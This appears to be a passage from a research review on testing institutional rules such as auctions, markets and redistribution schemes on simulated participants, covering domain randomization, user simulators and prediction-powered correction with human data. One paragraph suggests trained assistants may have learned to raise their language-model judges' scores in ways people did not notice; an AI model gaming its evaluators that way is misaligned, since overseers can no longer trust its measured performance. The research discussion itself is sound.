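The researchers then wrote a simple rule that works in a similar way. If the pool holds R units, the rule splits a share (R/200)²² of it equally and the rest in proportion to what players last returned. When the pool is 90% full, only about 10% is split equally, so the rule is nearly proportional until the pool is almost full. Simulations with the virtual players predicted that this rule would do about as well as the learned one, and in a new human experiment it did. This prediction is better evidence than the first, because the virtual players had not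 been trained on games under the simple rule.

People also did not find a way to beat the learned rule, at least over three games. In another experiment, the same groups played three games in a row under an improved version of the rule, and their earnings rose from the first game to the third. Under the proportional rule, earnings fell.

The improved version earned players more in total than the simple rule, but they rated the simple rule as fairer and wanted to play under it again. This may be partly because participants got an explanation of how the simple rule worked, but were told only that the learned rule's goal was to make everyone as much money as possible. A search optimizes only the goal it is given, and this goal left out something the players cared about.

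### Why the results differed

In tests with people, the AI Economist had no clear lead over its main rival on the goal it was designed for, while both of DeepMind's learned rules clearly beat theirs. One likely reason is that the AI Economist's simulated workers pursued their own reward and learned nothing from human play, while DeepMind's virtual players imitated people who had played the same game as the new participants.

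In the 2022 study, Koster and colleagues isolated this difference by training another rule in the same way, except that the simulated players tried to maximize their own earnings instead of imitating people. Of 736 participants who tried both rules, 57.2% preferred the one trained on imitations. When players started with unequal coins, the rule trained on self-interested players gave most of the pot to the three poorer players, who had three of the four votes. But among real people, the richest player soon stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off. When all players started with the same number of coins, the two rules were about equally popular.

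This is the closest parallel to the sliding robot in the research on institutions. The search found a strategy that depended on how its simulated players behaved, and the strategy failed when people behaved differently. The simulator's error did no harm where self-interested players imitated people well enough.

Human data is not always necessary, though. In *The Good Shepherd*, Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) trained a redistribution rule for a similar game without any. Their simulated players were still self-interested, but they learned during the game, as people do. They started with random contributions and gradually adjusted them over ten steps to earn more, and the training rewarded the rule for results over the whole process. In a test with 236 groups of people, the rule again outperformed four simple alternatives. However, 39% of the responses came from random replacements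 for people who had dropped out, which weakens the evidence. The researchers removed these responses from the analysis, but the remaining players had still been reacting to them.

The projects also differ in other ways, so we can't tell how much of the result is due to the simulated people. DeepMind's participants played the same game as the virtual players, while the AI Economist's participants played without trading and under a fixed tax. The results also depend on how strong the rivals were. The 2022 redistribution rule won 66% of the vote against equal shares but less than 55% against the best alternative the researchers knew, and the Saez tax was a strong rival too.

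Simulated players fitted to human play are also limited, because the data cover only the rules that those people faced. Tacchetti and colleagues describe this as a paradox, since a designer needs a good model of people to find a good rule, but needs data from people playing under that rule to build a good model. They warn that fitted players can behave quite wrongly under conditions far from those in the data.

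Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022), in *HCMD-zero*, dealt with this by alternating between search and human play. They recorded people playing under the current rule, fitted the virtual players to all the data so far, improved the rule a little, and recruited new people to play under the result. The seven cycles involved 1,656 participants and cost about $40,000. In every cycle but the last, they limited the search to 2,000 small adjustments to keep it close to rules people had played. New participants preferred the final rule to a strong rival rule not used in training.

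### The missing test with language model agents

No published study from 2025 or 2026 seems to optimize an institution's rules on language model agents and then test the winning rules with people. The closest studies each leave out part of the process. Shah and colleagues compare existing auction formats, and say that whether the effects of a design change carry over to people "requires separate validation". The experiment on group discussions tested a language model facilitator on both simulated and real groups, but it compared one facilitator with none instead of searching for the best one.

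*UnexpectedParrots* (2026) uses simulated participants to improve a questionnaire before people answer it, by checking the models' reasoning for signs that different groups would understand a question differently. It tests wording, where a mistake leaves a confusing question, rather than rules that participants could exploit. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) optimizes rules for sharing resources, but for simulated players whose behavior follows fixed rules rather than for language models or people.

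Without such a test, the existing projects are the best guide, and they give some reason for caution. Most of the language model agents in the market and auction studies resemble the self-interested players more than the imitations of people, because nobody fitted them to human play in the same game and many were told to maximize their own profit. They also have habits that a search could exploit. Chupilkin's traders, for example, gave away most of the gains when they posted prices.

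The missing test could use the existing experimental design. DeepMind's researchers have published the data from both their redistribution studies. Another team could replace the virtual players with language model agents, search for a rule in the same way, and let people vote between that rule and the one trained on imitations of people.

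## Domain randomization: testing a design on many simulated populations

A search program can exploit a simulator's flaw only if the flaw is present each time the program tests a design. Roboticists therefore often use domain randomization, which means training or testing on many varied versions of a simulator so that the result does not depend on one version's errors. For an institution, this would mean running each set of rules on many simulated populations instead of one.

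### Random colours and random friction

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained neural networks to find simple shapes on a table from a single camera image. The training images were simulated and unrealistic, with random colours, gradients or checkerboards on every surface, random lights, a slightly shifted camera and up to ten irrelevant objects. The idea was that with enough variety, the real world would be just one more variation to the network. On 480 real webcam images, the networks' average error in locating the shapes was about 1.5 centimetres.

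Some kinds of variety mattered much more than others. When Tobin and colleagues left the irrelevant objects out of the training images, the error on cluttered real tables rose from 1.8 to 7.2 centimetres. Leaving out random image noise made almost no difference.

In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) did the same with physics. Their simulated robot arm learned to push a puck to a target while 95 settings varied at random, including the friction under the puck and the delay between the arm's actions. The ranges were wide, with each part of the arm weighing between a quarter and four times its standard weight.

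A simple controller trained without this variation failed in all 10 of its trials on the real arm. The same kind of controller trained with it succeeded in 67% of 12 trials, and a controller with memory succeeded in 89% of 28. Memory helps because the controller can estimate from its first few movements how the puck slides, and adjust its push.

Here too, a single setting could make a large difference. When the researchers fixed the delay between actions during training and varied everything else, the success rate of the controller with memory fell from 89% to 29%. Fixing the weights of the arm's parts lowered it only to 64%.

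### Average score or worst score

Let S(d, μ) be the simulated score of design d under settings μ. Peng and colleagues maximized the average score over the settings. A designer of institutions could do the same, choosing the d with the highest

E[S(d, μ)], with μ drawn at random from the chosen range.

The designer could instead choose the d with the highest worst score,

min S(d, μ), taken over every μ in the range.

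Roboticists use this second objective too. In *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data*, Liu and David (2026) describe a method in which one program learns a task while another learns to disturb it.

Maximizing the average score is the right objective if people are like a random draw from the settings, because the chosen design then has the highest expected score with people. Maximizing the worst score relies on a weaker assumption, that people behave like the simulated population in at least one setting. The chosen design will then do no worse with people than its worst simulated score, but another design might do better. The designer can conclude that a design is best for people only if it scores highest in every setting and people behave like the simulated population in at least one of them.

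The two objectives also differ in how well they resist exploitation. In the earlier example, a search program can charge the winner of an auction any multiple k of their bid, and there are three bidders with values spread evenly from $0 to $49. Simulated bidders who always offer 85% of their value bring in about $31 when k is 1 and $37 when k is 1.2. Bidders who understand the rule bring in $24.50 in both cases. If the program tests both populations and maximizes the average, it still gains by raising k, from about $28 to $31, but if it maximizes the worst score it gains nothing, because that score stays at $24.50.

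None of these guarantees holds if real people fall outside the range, which is a reason to make the range wide. But if it is too wide, a single absurd population can determine the worst score, and many implausible ones can distort the average. The designer may then choose rules that are safe with unrealistic participants but produce mediocre results with real people.

Unlike a robot with memory, an institution with fixed rules also can't adapt to what it encounters. The rules of a sealed-bid auction stay the same even when this week's bidders are unusually cautious, so they have to suit the whole range of populations at once. A wide range does less harm to rules that respond to what participants do, such as DeepMind's learned rule for the shared pool.

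### From friction to free riders

A designer could apply the method to people as follows.

1. Fix the designs to compare and the goal on which to score them.
2. List what the simulation assumes about participants and their situation, and give each assumption a range. The list should include the language model, the wording of the prompt, the participants' personas, their payoffs, their attitudes to risk, the makeup of the group (for example, the share of free riders) and the number of rounds.
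3. Draw combinations of these settings at random, and run every design under each combination with the same random seeds.
4. Record each design's average score, its worst score and how often it leads. Send a design to the human trial only if it leads in all or nearly all of the settings.
5. Examine the settings in which the order changes, since these show which facts about people the choice depends on.

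Testing every combination is rarely practical. Four models, three wordings, three sets of personas, two payoff schedules, three attitudes to risk, three group makeups and two lengths give 1,296 combinations. Testing five designs on a random sample of 50 combinations, with ten markets per design in each combination, requires 2,500 markets.

Liu and David distinguish visual randomization, which changes how a scene looks, from dynamics randomization, which changes how it behaves. The distinction is also useful for institutions. Prompt wording, names and the order of the options are like colours on a table. They change how the game looks and should not change which rules are better, so if the ranking of the designs depends on them, the simulation is unreliable. For example, calling a sanction a "fee" instead of a "punishment" should not reverse its effect. Risk attitudes and the share of free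 riders are more like friction. They can legitimately change which rules are better, and the designer varies them because nobody knows their true values.

But a designer cannot set a risk attitude exactly, the way an engineer sets friction in a simulator. Telling language models to avoid risk changed their bids even in second-price auctions, where risk attitude should not affect bids. So the designer has to measure the range of behavior the prompts produce, rather than infer it from the instructions. Payoffs and the number of rounds are easier because code sets them exactly, but adding rounds is not enough to simulate learning if the agents play the fiftieth round as they played the first.

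### One market on four models

Chupilkin's market experiment varied only one of these settings, the model, but that is enough to show how the objectives work. The table gives efficiency in percent. The largest shortfall is the biggest difference, across models, between the efficiency of a set of rules and that of the best rules for the same model.

| Rules | Average | Worst score | Largest shortfall | Worst score without Gemini |
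|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | 88.6 | 63.8 | 17.6 | 63.8 |
| Continuous double auction | 71.5 | 35.2 | 64.8 | 80.4 |
| Posted-offer market | 66.5 | 54.8 | 31.8 | 54.8 |
| Posted-bid market | 66.2 | 51.1 | 40.2 | 51.1 |
| Bilateral bargaining | 56.4 | 33.2 | 48.2 | 33.2 |

Across all four models, the call market has the best average score, the best worst-case score and the smallest shortfall. But Claude's traders did better in the double auction, so a designer who required a design to lead in every setting would reject every design.

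This doesn't show that people would do best in a call market. The double auction's worst score is the second lowest among the designs, yet people did better in it than in the sealed-offer market that most resembles the call market.

The choice also depends on a single model. Without Gemini, the double auction's worst score is more than 16 points above any other design's, and its largest shortfall shrinks to 11.9, below the call market's 17.6. Human traders usually come close to full efficiency in double auctions, so a designer could reasonably argue that Gemini's 35.2% is outside the range of human behavior, that the simulated range was therefore too wide, and that Gemini should be dropped. The argument is not conclusive, because people have not traded under Chupilkin's exact rules.

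In other ways, the range was too narrow. All four models traded with the same values and costs for five periods, and in the double auction each trader had one turn per period. If the one-turn limit reduces the double auction's performance, it does so for every model, so testing more models would not reveal it. The robot arm had the same problem when training varied everything except the delay between actions.

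### Errors that the models share

The main objection to randomizing over language models is that their errors are not independent. Companies train their models on much of the same text and then train them in similar ways to be helpful assistants, so all the models in a panel can give the same wrong answer.

In the auction study by Shah and colleagues, people and models made different errors in sealed second-price auctions where the bidders' values were partly common. Of the human bids that missed the best bid, 80% were too high, compared with about 8% for GPT-4o, 30% for Claude and zero for Gemini. The two other models also mostly bid too low. However the designer weights the three large models, no more than 30% of the mixture's missed bids will be too high, so people fall outside the simulated range. The three models still ranked most auction formats in the same order as people did, but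 their shared error would mislead a seller who wants to predict revenue.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found shared errors on a larger scale. The study had 451 people play customers contacting an automated assistant about flights or shop orders, and compared them with 31 language model simulators on the same 165 tasks. The simulated customers were too cooperative and too alike. They gave all their details at the start, rarely seemed unsure, and changed course without objecting when the assistant made a mistake, whereas people tended to push back. As a result, the assistant succeeded more often with simulated customers than with real ones. On an index of similarity to people, the best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100, while different groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7.

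A small extension of the earlier model shows how much shared errors limit a panel. Suppose each model's error in the difference between two designs has variance σ², and the errors of any two models have correlation c. The average over K models then has an error with variance

σ² × (c + (1 − c)/K).

Adding models shrinks only the second term. In the earlier example, where the true gap and the standard deviation of each design's error were both 5 points, a single model reversed the order of the designs about 24% of the time. Averaging four models with unrelated errors would cut this to 8%. If the correlation between the models' errors is 0.6, four models would cut it only to 20%, and adding more could not bring it below 18%.

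### Adding populations with different errors

If more models of the same kind add little, the designer can look for simulated participants whose errors come from elsewhere.

Base models are one possibility. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright et al., 2026) compared seven of them with instruction-trained versions of the same models. Each model continued real conversations from sources such as Reddit and chats with AI assistants. The base models' text was more varied and closer to what people wrote. The instruction-trained models also predicted their own text far better than human text, while the base models predicted both about equally well, as expected if their text and human text came from the same distribution.

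Base models sometimes wander off topic, and in long conversations they can lose track of what the speaker wanted. Kang and colleagues therefore had a base model write several candidate replies and an instruction-trained model choose one without editing it. This gave the best overall results. But the evidence is about conversation, and a simulated bidder also has to understand the auction. Base models from different companies also learn from much of the same text, so adding them mainly removes the errors that come from assistant training.

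Models fitted to human behavior have a different source of information. Examples are Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on a large collection of choices from psychology experiments, and the virtual players that DeepMind fitted to recorded games. Much simpler programs can also help, such as the one that imitates conditional cooperators or Gode and Sunder's random traders. All of these make mistakes too, but there is little reason to expect the same mistakes that a chat assistant makes, so a ranking of designs that holds for all of them is stronger evidence than agreement among ten assistants.

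The designer can also add unhelpful participants, who are impatient, suspicious, forgetful or vague. This counters the excessive cooperation that Zhou and colleagues found. But someone has to decide how many to add and how unhelpful to make them, and exaggerated rudeness makes the range of simulated populations too wide.

*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) uses recorded human conversations to set these limits. A program writes instructions for a set of simulated users, who all have the same task but behave differently. Each resulting conversation becomes a list of 19 numbers, such as words per message and how often the user objects. The coverage score combines the distance from each real user to the nearest simulated one, which penalizes a range that is too narrow, with the distance from each simulated user to the nearest real one, which penalizes a range that is too wide. A language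 model then repeatedly rewrites the program to improve coverage and a separate measure of how human the users seem.

In a blind test with shop conversations, human judges judged these simulated users to be human 80.4% of the time, compared with 80.0% for real users and 46.5% for the standard simulator. The search produced a similar range of behavior when it started with only cooperative traits, so the difficult users were not just a result of the starting traits. The same approach could work for bidders or group members, but only where recordings of real ones exist.

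### Assistants trained on varied simulated users

The closest tests of domain randomization with people come from the training of AI assistants. In these tests, the assistant corresponds to the institution being improved, and simulated users correspond to its participants. Researchers train one assistant on varied simulated users and another on standard ones, then have real people use both.

*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* includes a test of this kind. The researchers trained two copies of Google's Gemma 4 on the same number of successful customer-service conversations. One copy was trained only on conversations with the standard simulated user, and the other on conversations with a mixture of standard and varied users. Then 36 people held 239 chats with the two assistants, without knowing which was which. The assistant trained on the mixture completed 36.4% of its tasks, compared with 29.5%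 for the other. It took unwanted actions in 10.2% of its chats, compared with 18.6% for the other.

These results favour variation, but the evidence is weak. If the chats were split about evenly, the standard error of the 6.9-point difference in task success is about 6 points, and larger if chats by the same person resemble each other. Comparing the assistants within the same tasks gives a stronger result, with the odds of success about twice as high for the assistant trained on the mixture. The people also did not act entirely independently, because a language model followed each conversation and suggested what they might say next, although they could ignore the suggestions.

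A larger study suggests that realism matters more than variety. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small assistant by reinforcement learning, changing only the simulated user. One simulated user was a language model told to play a person, and another was the same model after further training on the human side of real chats. Then 283 people compared pairs of assistants on writing tasks. The assistant trained with the role-playing model won 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained assistant, no better than chance, while the one trained with the model fitted to real chats won 58.1%.

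Suh and colleagues tested varied personas on a benchmark that is built from real conversations and checks each reply against a list of requirements. They did not test the personas with people.

| Simulated user in training | Requirements met (%) |
|---|---|
| None (untrained assistant) | 51.1 |
| Role-player | 53.6 |
| Role-player, with a real user's first message | 56.6 |
| Role-player with varied personas | 57.7 |
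| Fitted to human chats | 61.5 |

Varied personas helped, but they still did worse than the fitted user. Replacing the role-playing model with newer and larger ones brought no significant improvement, while a larger fitted user produced a better assistant.

A simulator that trains a good assistant does not necessarily score well on similarity to people. In the comparison by Zhou and colleagues, four small models trained to imitate users or human behavior scored between 46.9 and 67.2 on the index, below the best ordinary models. The tasks and models differed from those of Suh and colleagues, so the results may not conflict. But a designer should be careful about choosing simulated participants by one overall score for resemblance to people.

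Training a model under varied conditions can also help it handle problems it wasn't trained on. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to use software tools despite misspelled requests, duplicate tools and misleading descriptions. The model also became better at recovering from failures such as timeouts, which were absent from its training, closing about 27% of the gap between its performance with and without those failures. The variation did not measurably reduce its performance on ordinary tasks. However, the study had no human participants, and retrying a failed request is a much simpler skill to transfer than understanding how people bid.

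Suh and colleagues also provide a test of whether agreement across simulators predicts people's preferences. They ran each trained assistant with five simulated users, including a fitted one not used in training. The assistant trained on the fitted user scored highest with all five, and people preferred it too. But all five also scored the assistant trained on the plain role-player 12 to 20 points out of 100 higher than the untrained assistant, and people saw no difference between those two.

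The tasks may explain part of this, since the people only did writing tasks. The scoring is another likely cause, because the same two language models that judged every conversation had also supplied the rewards during training. The assistants may have learned to raise these models' scores in ways that people did not notice. Varying the users cannot correct an error in the judges. Auctions and markets mostly avoid this problem because ordinary code calculates the result. A pretest of group discussions may need a language model to score them, and the designer should then vary that model as well.

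## Measuring and correcting the gap with human data

Testing designs on many simulated populations shows how much their ranking depends on assumptions about people, but not which assumptions are right. Only trials with people can show that, and a designer can run only a few. Reality-gap estimation pairs each real trial with a simulated one to measure the simulator's error and correct for it. The designer can either adjust the simulator until it behaves like reality or leave it alone and correct its estimates.

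### Fitting a simulator to a robot

In *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop* (2018), Chebotar, Handa and colleagues wanted a robot arm to swing a peg on a soft rope into a hole. Their method, SimOpt, starts with a rough range for each physical setting, such as how easily the rope bends, then repeats four steps.

1. Train a controller in simulation, on settings drawn from the current ranges.
2. Run that controller three times on the real robot and record the movements.
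3. Run it in simulation under thousands of different settings, and measure how far each simulated movement is from the real ones.
4. Shift the ranges towards the settings that came closest, but only by a limited amount, so that they stay near those on which the controller trained.

At first the real robot missed the hole. After two rounds, which took only six real runs in total, it succeeded in 90% of 20 trials. A different arm learned to open a drawer in all 20 trials after one round. In a simulated version of the drawer task, controllers trained with a very wide range of cabinet positions reached the handle but failed to open the drawer.

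SimOpt describes the settings with a single bell-shaped distribution, so it looks for one region that fits. *BayesSim* (Ramos, Possas and Fox, 2019) estimates how probable every combination of settings is, given the recorded movements. This matters when several combinations fit equally well. In one test, a cart balances a pole of unknown length and weight, and a long light pole explains the movements about as well as a short heavy one. BayesSim keeps both explanations, and the controller trains on both. But the "real" movements in these tests came from the simulator itself, run with settings the researchers knew, so the tests show that the method can recover the right settings when the simulator is otherwise correct.

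Ramos and colleagues also compared two tasks in which a simulated arm moves an object across a table. When the arm could keep pushing and correct its mistakes, training on a wide range of friction worked well. When it had only one attempt to slide the object to the target, training on the wide range worked poorly, and training on the fitted range worked much better. An auction with fixed rules is more like the sliding task, so its designer has more to gain from knowing what the bidders are like.

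When several explanations fit the same data, the problem is more serious with people than with poles. Suppose contributions to a public goods game fall from 10 coins to 3. Either selfish players who gradually learn to keep their coins or conditional cooperators could produce this pattern. If the designer then lets players pay to punish each other, selfish players have no reason to do so, and contributions stay low. Conditional cooperators may punish the free riders, and contributions rise. A simulator fitted to the game without punishment could contain either kind of player, so even if it fit perfectly, the designer could not use it to decide whether to add punishment.

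### Agents fitted to one game and tested on 1,500 others

A designer can adjust the mixture of prompts given to a language model, although the model has no physical parameter such as friction to tune. In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2026) fitted such a mixture to data from a small experiment, then tested it on a very large family of new games.

Their starting point, or seed, was a game in which two players each request between 11 and 20 shekels. Both receive what they request, and a player who requests exactly one less than the other gets an extra 20. A player who doesn't think about the opponent asks for 20. A player who expects the opponent to ask for 20 asks for 19, one who expects 19 asks for 18, and so on. People most often asked for 17, but their requests varied a lot. GPT-4o with no added instructions asked for 19 in 87% of plays.

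Manning and Horton wrote ten prompts that describe different depths of reasoning, such as "You vary between a 1, 2, and 3-level thinker." They then calculated which mixture of prompts came closest to the published choices of fewer than 200 people. In that mixture, 47% of the agents reasoned one to three steps ahead, 34% varied between zero and five steps, and most of the rest picked low numbers at random or took the safest option.

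The researchers tested the mixture on two other versions of the game, which had different payoffs and whose human results they had not used for fitting. The distance between the simulated and human choices was 84% smaller than with unadjusted GPT-4o in one version and 71% smaller in the other. This test was important because agents can fit the seed game well and still predict other versions poorly. A rival set of agents, each told to always pick a particular number, matched the seed game perfectly but did worse than unadjusted GPT-4o on both other versions. If the researchers had only held back data from some of the seed game's players, they would have missed this failure. A designer who fits simulated participants should likewise hold back all the human data from at least one set of rules.

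For the main test, the researchers varied six features of the game, including the range of numbers, the size of the bonus and the condition for winning it, which gave 883,320 different games. In one, players choose a number between 5 and 14, receive two points less than their number, and each get 10 extra points if their numbers differ by exactly six. The researchers drew 1,500 games at random and recruited 4,500 people, about three for each game. After exclusions, 4,249 people and 1,490 games remained.

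The score was the probability each method had given to the numbers people chose. On average, the fitted agents gave those numbers 1.54 times as much probability as unadjusted GPT-4o did, 1.48 times as much as a cognitive hierarchy model did, and 1.38 times as much as the game's equilibrium did. In a cognitive hierarchy model, players reason to different depths and each assumes that the others reason less deeply. The fitted agents outperformed unadjusted GPT-4o in 71.5% of the games, the cognitive hierarchy model in 64%, and the equilibrium in 62%.

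These margins are partly due to weak comparison methods. The fitted agents' margin over uniform guessing, which treats every permitted number as equally likely, was only 1.22, so uniform guessing did better on average than the other three comparison methods. The cognitive hierarchy model also used a standard value from earlier research for how deeply people reason, and might have done better with a value suited to these games.

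Because the researchers drew the games at random from a list fixed in advance, the average result applies to the whole list, even if some of the games were in GPT-4o's training data. A designer with a fixed list of candidate rules could do the same by testing a random sample of them with people.

The experiment covers only initial play, in which each person made one choice and could not learn from the result. It therefore gives no evidence about rules that work through experience, as punishment does. It also measures how well the agents predict individual choices, rather than whether they correctly rank the games by an outcome such as the players' total earnings. Three people per game would be far too few to establish a human ranking.

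### Correcting the estimate instead of the simulator

The second approach treats the simulator as a black box. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for experiments in which a few careful measurements accompany many predictions from a machine-learning system. For a pretest, the estimate of a design's average score with people is

(average simulated score) + (average of human score − simulated score over the paired cases).

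Suppose a designer simulates thousands of sessions of one auction design, each with different bidder values, and the average revenue is 72. The designer then picks five sessions at random and runs them with people who receive the same values.

| Session | People | Simulation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 75 | −13 |
| 2 | 55 | 66 | −11 |
| 3 | 70 | 80 | −10 |
| 4 | 58 | 71 | −13 |
| 5 | 65 | 78 | −13 |
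| Average | 62 | 74 | −12 |

The corrected estimate is 72 − 12 = 60. The human average alone is 62, but the five sessions happened to have favourable values, since their simulated versions averaged 74 instead of 72. The correction adjusts for this.

The method does not require the simulator to be accurate. As long as the paired cases are a random sample of all the cases, any constant error cancels, and a simulator that is wrong in erratic ways only makes the estimate less precise. To limit that loss, *PPI++* (2023) gives the simulation a weight λ, so that the estimate becomes

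(human average) + λ × (simulated average over all cases − simulated average over the paired cases).

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 ignores the simulation. The best λ depends on the correlation ρ between human and simulated scores across cases. With that λ and unlimited simulation, the variance of the estimate is 1 − ρ² times the variance of the human average. *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference* (Broska and Howes, 2026) derives a formula of the same form for grouped data.

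Take 50 human cases whose scores have a standard deviation of 20. The standard error of their average is 20/√50 = 2.83.

| Correlation between human and simulated scores | Standard error | Human cases needed for this precision without simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.83 | 50 |
| 0.3 | 2.70 | 55 |
| 0.5 | 2.45 | 67 |
| 0.9 | 1.23 | 263 |

The gain is small until the correlation is high. No matter how many sessions the designer simulates, a correlation of 0.5 adds the equivalent of 17 human cases, while one of 0.9 adds the equivalent of 213. A designer who plans a trial as if simulated cases were human ones will therefore recruit too few people, a mistake that *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) warns against.

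Results from social science have so far been near the top of the table. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones. The combined data were at most as informative as 11,275 human decisions, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35. Another study used 100 human responses to correct simulated answers to two large surveys, and the gain was at most 14%.

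With very few human cases, the simulation can make the estimate worse, because the designer has to estimate the best weight from the same cases and an error in the weight adds noise. In *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculated that, for normally distributed scores, the weighted method is more precise than the human average only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of human cases. The threshold is about 0.14 for 50 cases, 0.35 for ten and 0.5 for six. They also found that the usual confidence intervals are too narrow when the same cases supply both the weight and the estimate. Splitting the cases in half avoids this problem but raises the threshold, to about 0.58 for ten cases.

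### Saving a quarter of the robot trials

In robotics, the correlation can be high enough to make the method worthwhile. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, applied it to robot arms in a system called SureSim. To test how well a control program handles objects it has not trained on, they collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. For each one they made a 3D model from a photograph, scaled it to the right size, and placed it in a simulated copy of the laboratory.

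One program had learned only to pick up a tomato and put it on a plate. The researchers scored its attempts with other objects from 0 to 1, and its real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72. Using 60 objects tested both in reality and in simulation, plus 700 tested only in simulation, the confidence interval for the program's average score was 0.160 wide, compared with 0.187 for the real trials alone. Adding the simulations reduced the number of real trials needed for the narrower interval by over 25%. For a general-purpose program with a correlation of 0.59, the reduction was over 20%.

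A correlation of 0.72 could in theory save about half of the trials. SureSim probably saves less because it always gives the simulation full weight and because its intervals are wider, which keeps them valid for small samples and any pattern of scores.

The general-purpose program started from four positions, one much harder than the others in both reality and simulation. When the researchers left out the hard position, the correlation fell from 0.59 to −0.05, and the simulation saved nothing. The simulator distinguished the hard position from the easy ones but could not predict which objects would cause trouble at the easy ones.

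Getting useful correlations also required pairing the real and simulated runs carefully. The researchers used the same random seed for both, because the control programs make random choices. For each real attempt, they averaged 20 simulated ones from slightly different starting points, which removed much of the chance variation on the simulated side. A designer of institutions can easily copy this averaging by running each simulated session many times with the same values.

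### Why a session is harder to correct than a robot trial

When people interact, a case is a whole session, so fifty participants in groups of five provide only ten cases. If the scores of people in the same group have a correlation of 0.3, the standard error of the human average in the earlier example is 4.2, not the 2.83 that a designer would report by treating participants as independent. Broska and Howes tested the standard method on television news, using a face-recognition system that identifies politicians on screen. The method ignored the similarity of related observations, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value less than 60% of the time.

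Broska and Howes provide a version that allows for groups and can restore the intended 95%. But its guarantee depends on having many groups, and experiments on institutions often have a dozen or fewer per design. The result of Mani and colleagues is also a serious obstacle at that size, because with six sessions the simulation adds precision only if the correlation between human and simulated sessions is above 0.5.

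Such correlations are hard to achieve because simulated sessions can be only loosely matched to human ones. A roboticist can put the same object in the same place in the simulation and in reality. A market designer can give simulated traders the same values, costs and order of arrival as a human group, but cannot copy the people. For example, a human group may do badly because two members are stubborn, and the simulated session has no counterpart to their stubbornness.

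If every session has the same set-up, as in Chupilkin's markets, the simulated sessions differ only through randomness in the model's replies. That randomness is unrelated to why one human group trades better than another, so the expected correlation between simulated and human results is zero, and the corrected estimate is no more precise than the human average. Varying the set-up helps because, when the program draws new values for each auction, high values raise revenue both with people and in the simulation. But auction theory predicts this too, and a designer can use the theoretical revenue in the same formula instead. Simulating bidders with a language model is worthwhile here only if the simulated results follow human results more closely than the theory does.

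The hardest problem is that an error measured under one set of rules may not hold under another. In Teo's public goods games, people gave 3.0 coins in the last round without punishment, and the largest model gave 8.0. A designer with human data only for the game without punishment would subtract 5.0 coins from the model's results. With punishment, the model gave 7.5 coins, so the corrected forecast would be 2.5. People actually gave 15.2, so the correction would increase the error from 7.7 coins to 12.7.

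The same correction also leaves the ranking unchanged, because it adds the same amount to every design. The game without punishment still ranks first in the corrected simulation, by 3.0 to 2.5. Averaging the errors over several tested designs would not change the ranking either, because the average is still a single number added to every design.

A more flexible method uses the paired cases to predict the error from features of each case. Hullman and colleagues describe this as learning a bias correction. If a simulation overrates sealed-bid auctions and underrates clock auctions, for example, this method could adjust the simulated results for each design. But it would need human results for many designs, and its correction for a rule unlike any of them would still be a guess.

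So the designer needs human sessions under both new designs to correct the comparison between them reliably. Hullman and colleagues ask whether researchers who have enough human data to estimate the bias would be just as happy using the human data alone. For most comparisons of institutions they probably would, because the sessions needed for the correction already show which design people do better under. The simulation is more useful earlier, in helping the designer decide which designs to test with people.

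### Exploring with a simulation and using it as evidence

Hullman and colleagues distinguish between using simulations to explore and using them as evidence. Researchers who explore look for promising designs and rely on human studies to judge them, while researchers who use simulations as evidence draw conclusions about people directly from the simulated results.

Many researchers support the second use by showing that a simulation matches people in one setting and then relying on it in a related one. Hullman and colleagues argue that, however close the match, this cannot justify a firm conclusion unless two conditions hold. The model must not have trained on the cases used to judge it, and its errors must be unrelated to whatever the researcher is comparing. For example, a simulation that overrates every auction format by the same amount meets the second condition, but one that is wrong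 only about the clock auction does not.

Even highly accurate labels can lead to the second kind of failure. Hullman and colleagues cite an analysis of labels from a language model that were correct 90% of the time. When the researchers used these labels in a regression, its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. Prediction-powered inference deals with this problem by measuring the errors on human data, so Hullman and colleagues accept it as a basis for evidence when its assumptions hold.

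Exploring is less risky because a bad suggestion doesn't lead directly to a bad rule, but it can still waste human trials. In the replication by Cui and colleagues, language models produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant with people. In a smaller set of simulated bargaining, auctions and other interactions, the simulation got the direction right for 10 of 12 effects, and both failures were among the smaller effects.

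Hullman and colleagues also expect simulated rankings to be coarser than they appear. If a simulation ranks 40 designs, perhaps only the difference between the top ten and the bottom ten is meaningful. They suggest that laboratories could find out how coarse the rankings are by routinely reporting both how they used simulations to choose their experiments and what the human results were.

### From many designs to a human trial

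A designer can build that reporting into the pretest.

1. List the candidate designs and fix the goal. Add two existing designs that people have clearly ranked in an earlier experiment, preferably a little-known one that the model is unlikely to have memorized.
2. Simulate every design with several kinds of simulated participants.
3. Check the two known designs. If some of the simulated participants put them in the wrong order, drop those participants or refit them, and check again with a different known pair.
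4. Shortlist the best few designs instead of only the first, because errors in its favour probably helped it to come first.
5. Draw one more design at random from the lower half of the ranking.
6. Assign groups of people at random to the shortlisted designs and the low-ranked one. Decide the number of groups in advance, since too few would make the human results too imprecise to judge the simulation.
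7. Choose the design that does best with people. Report every simulated and human score, and the regret of the simulation's first choice.

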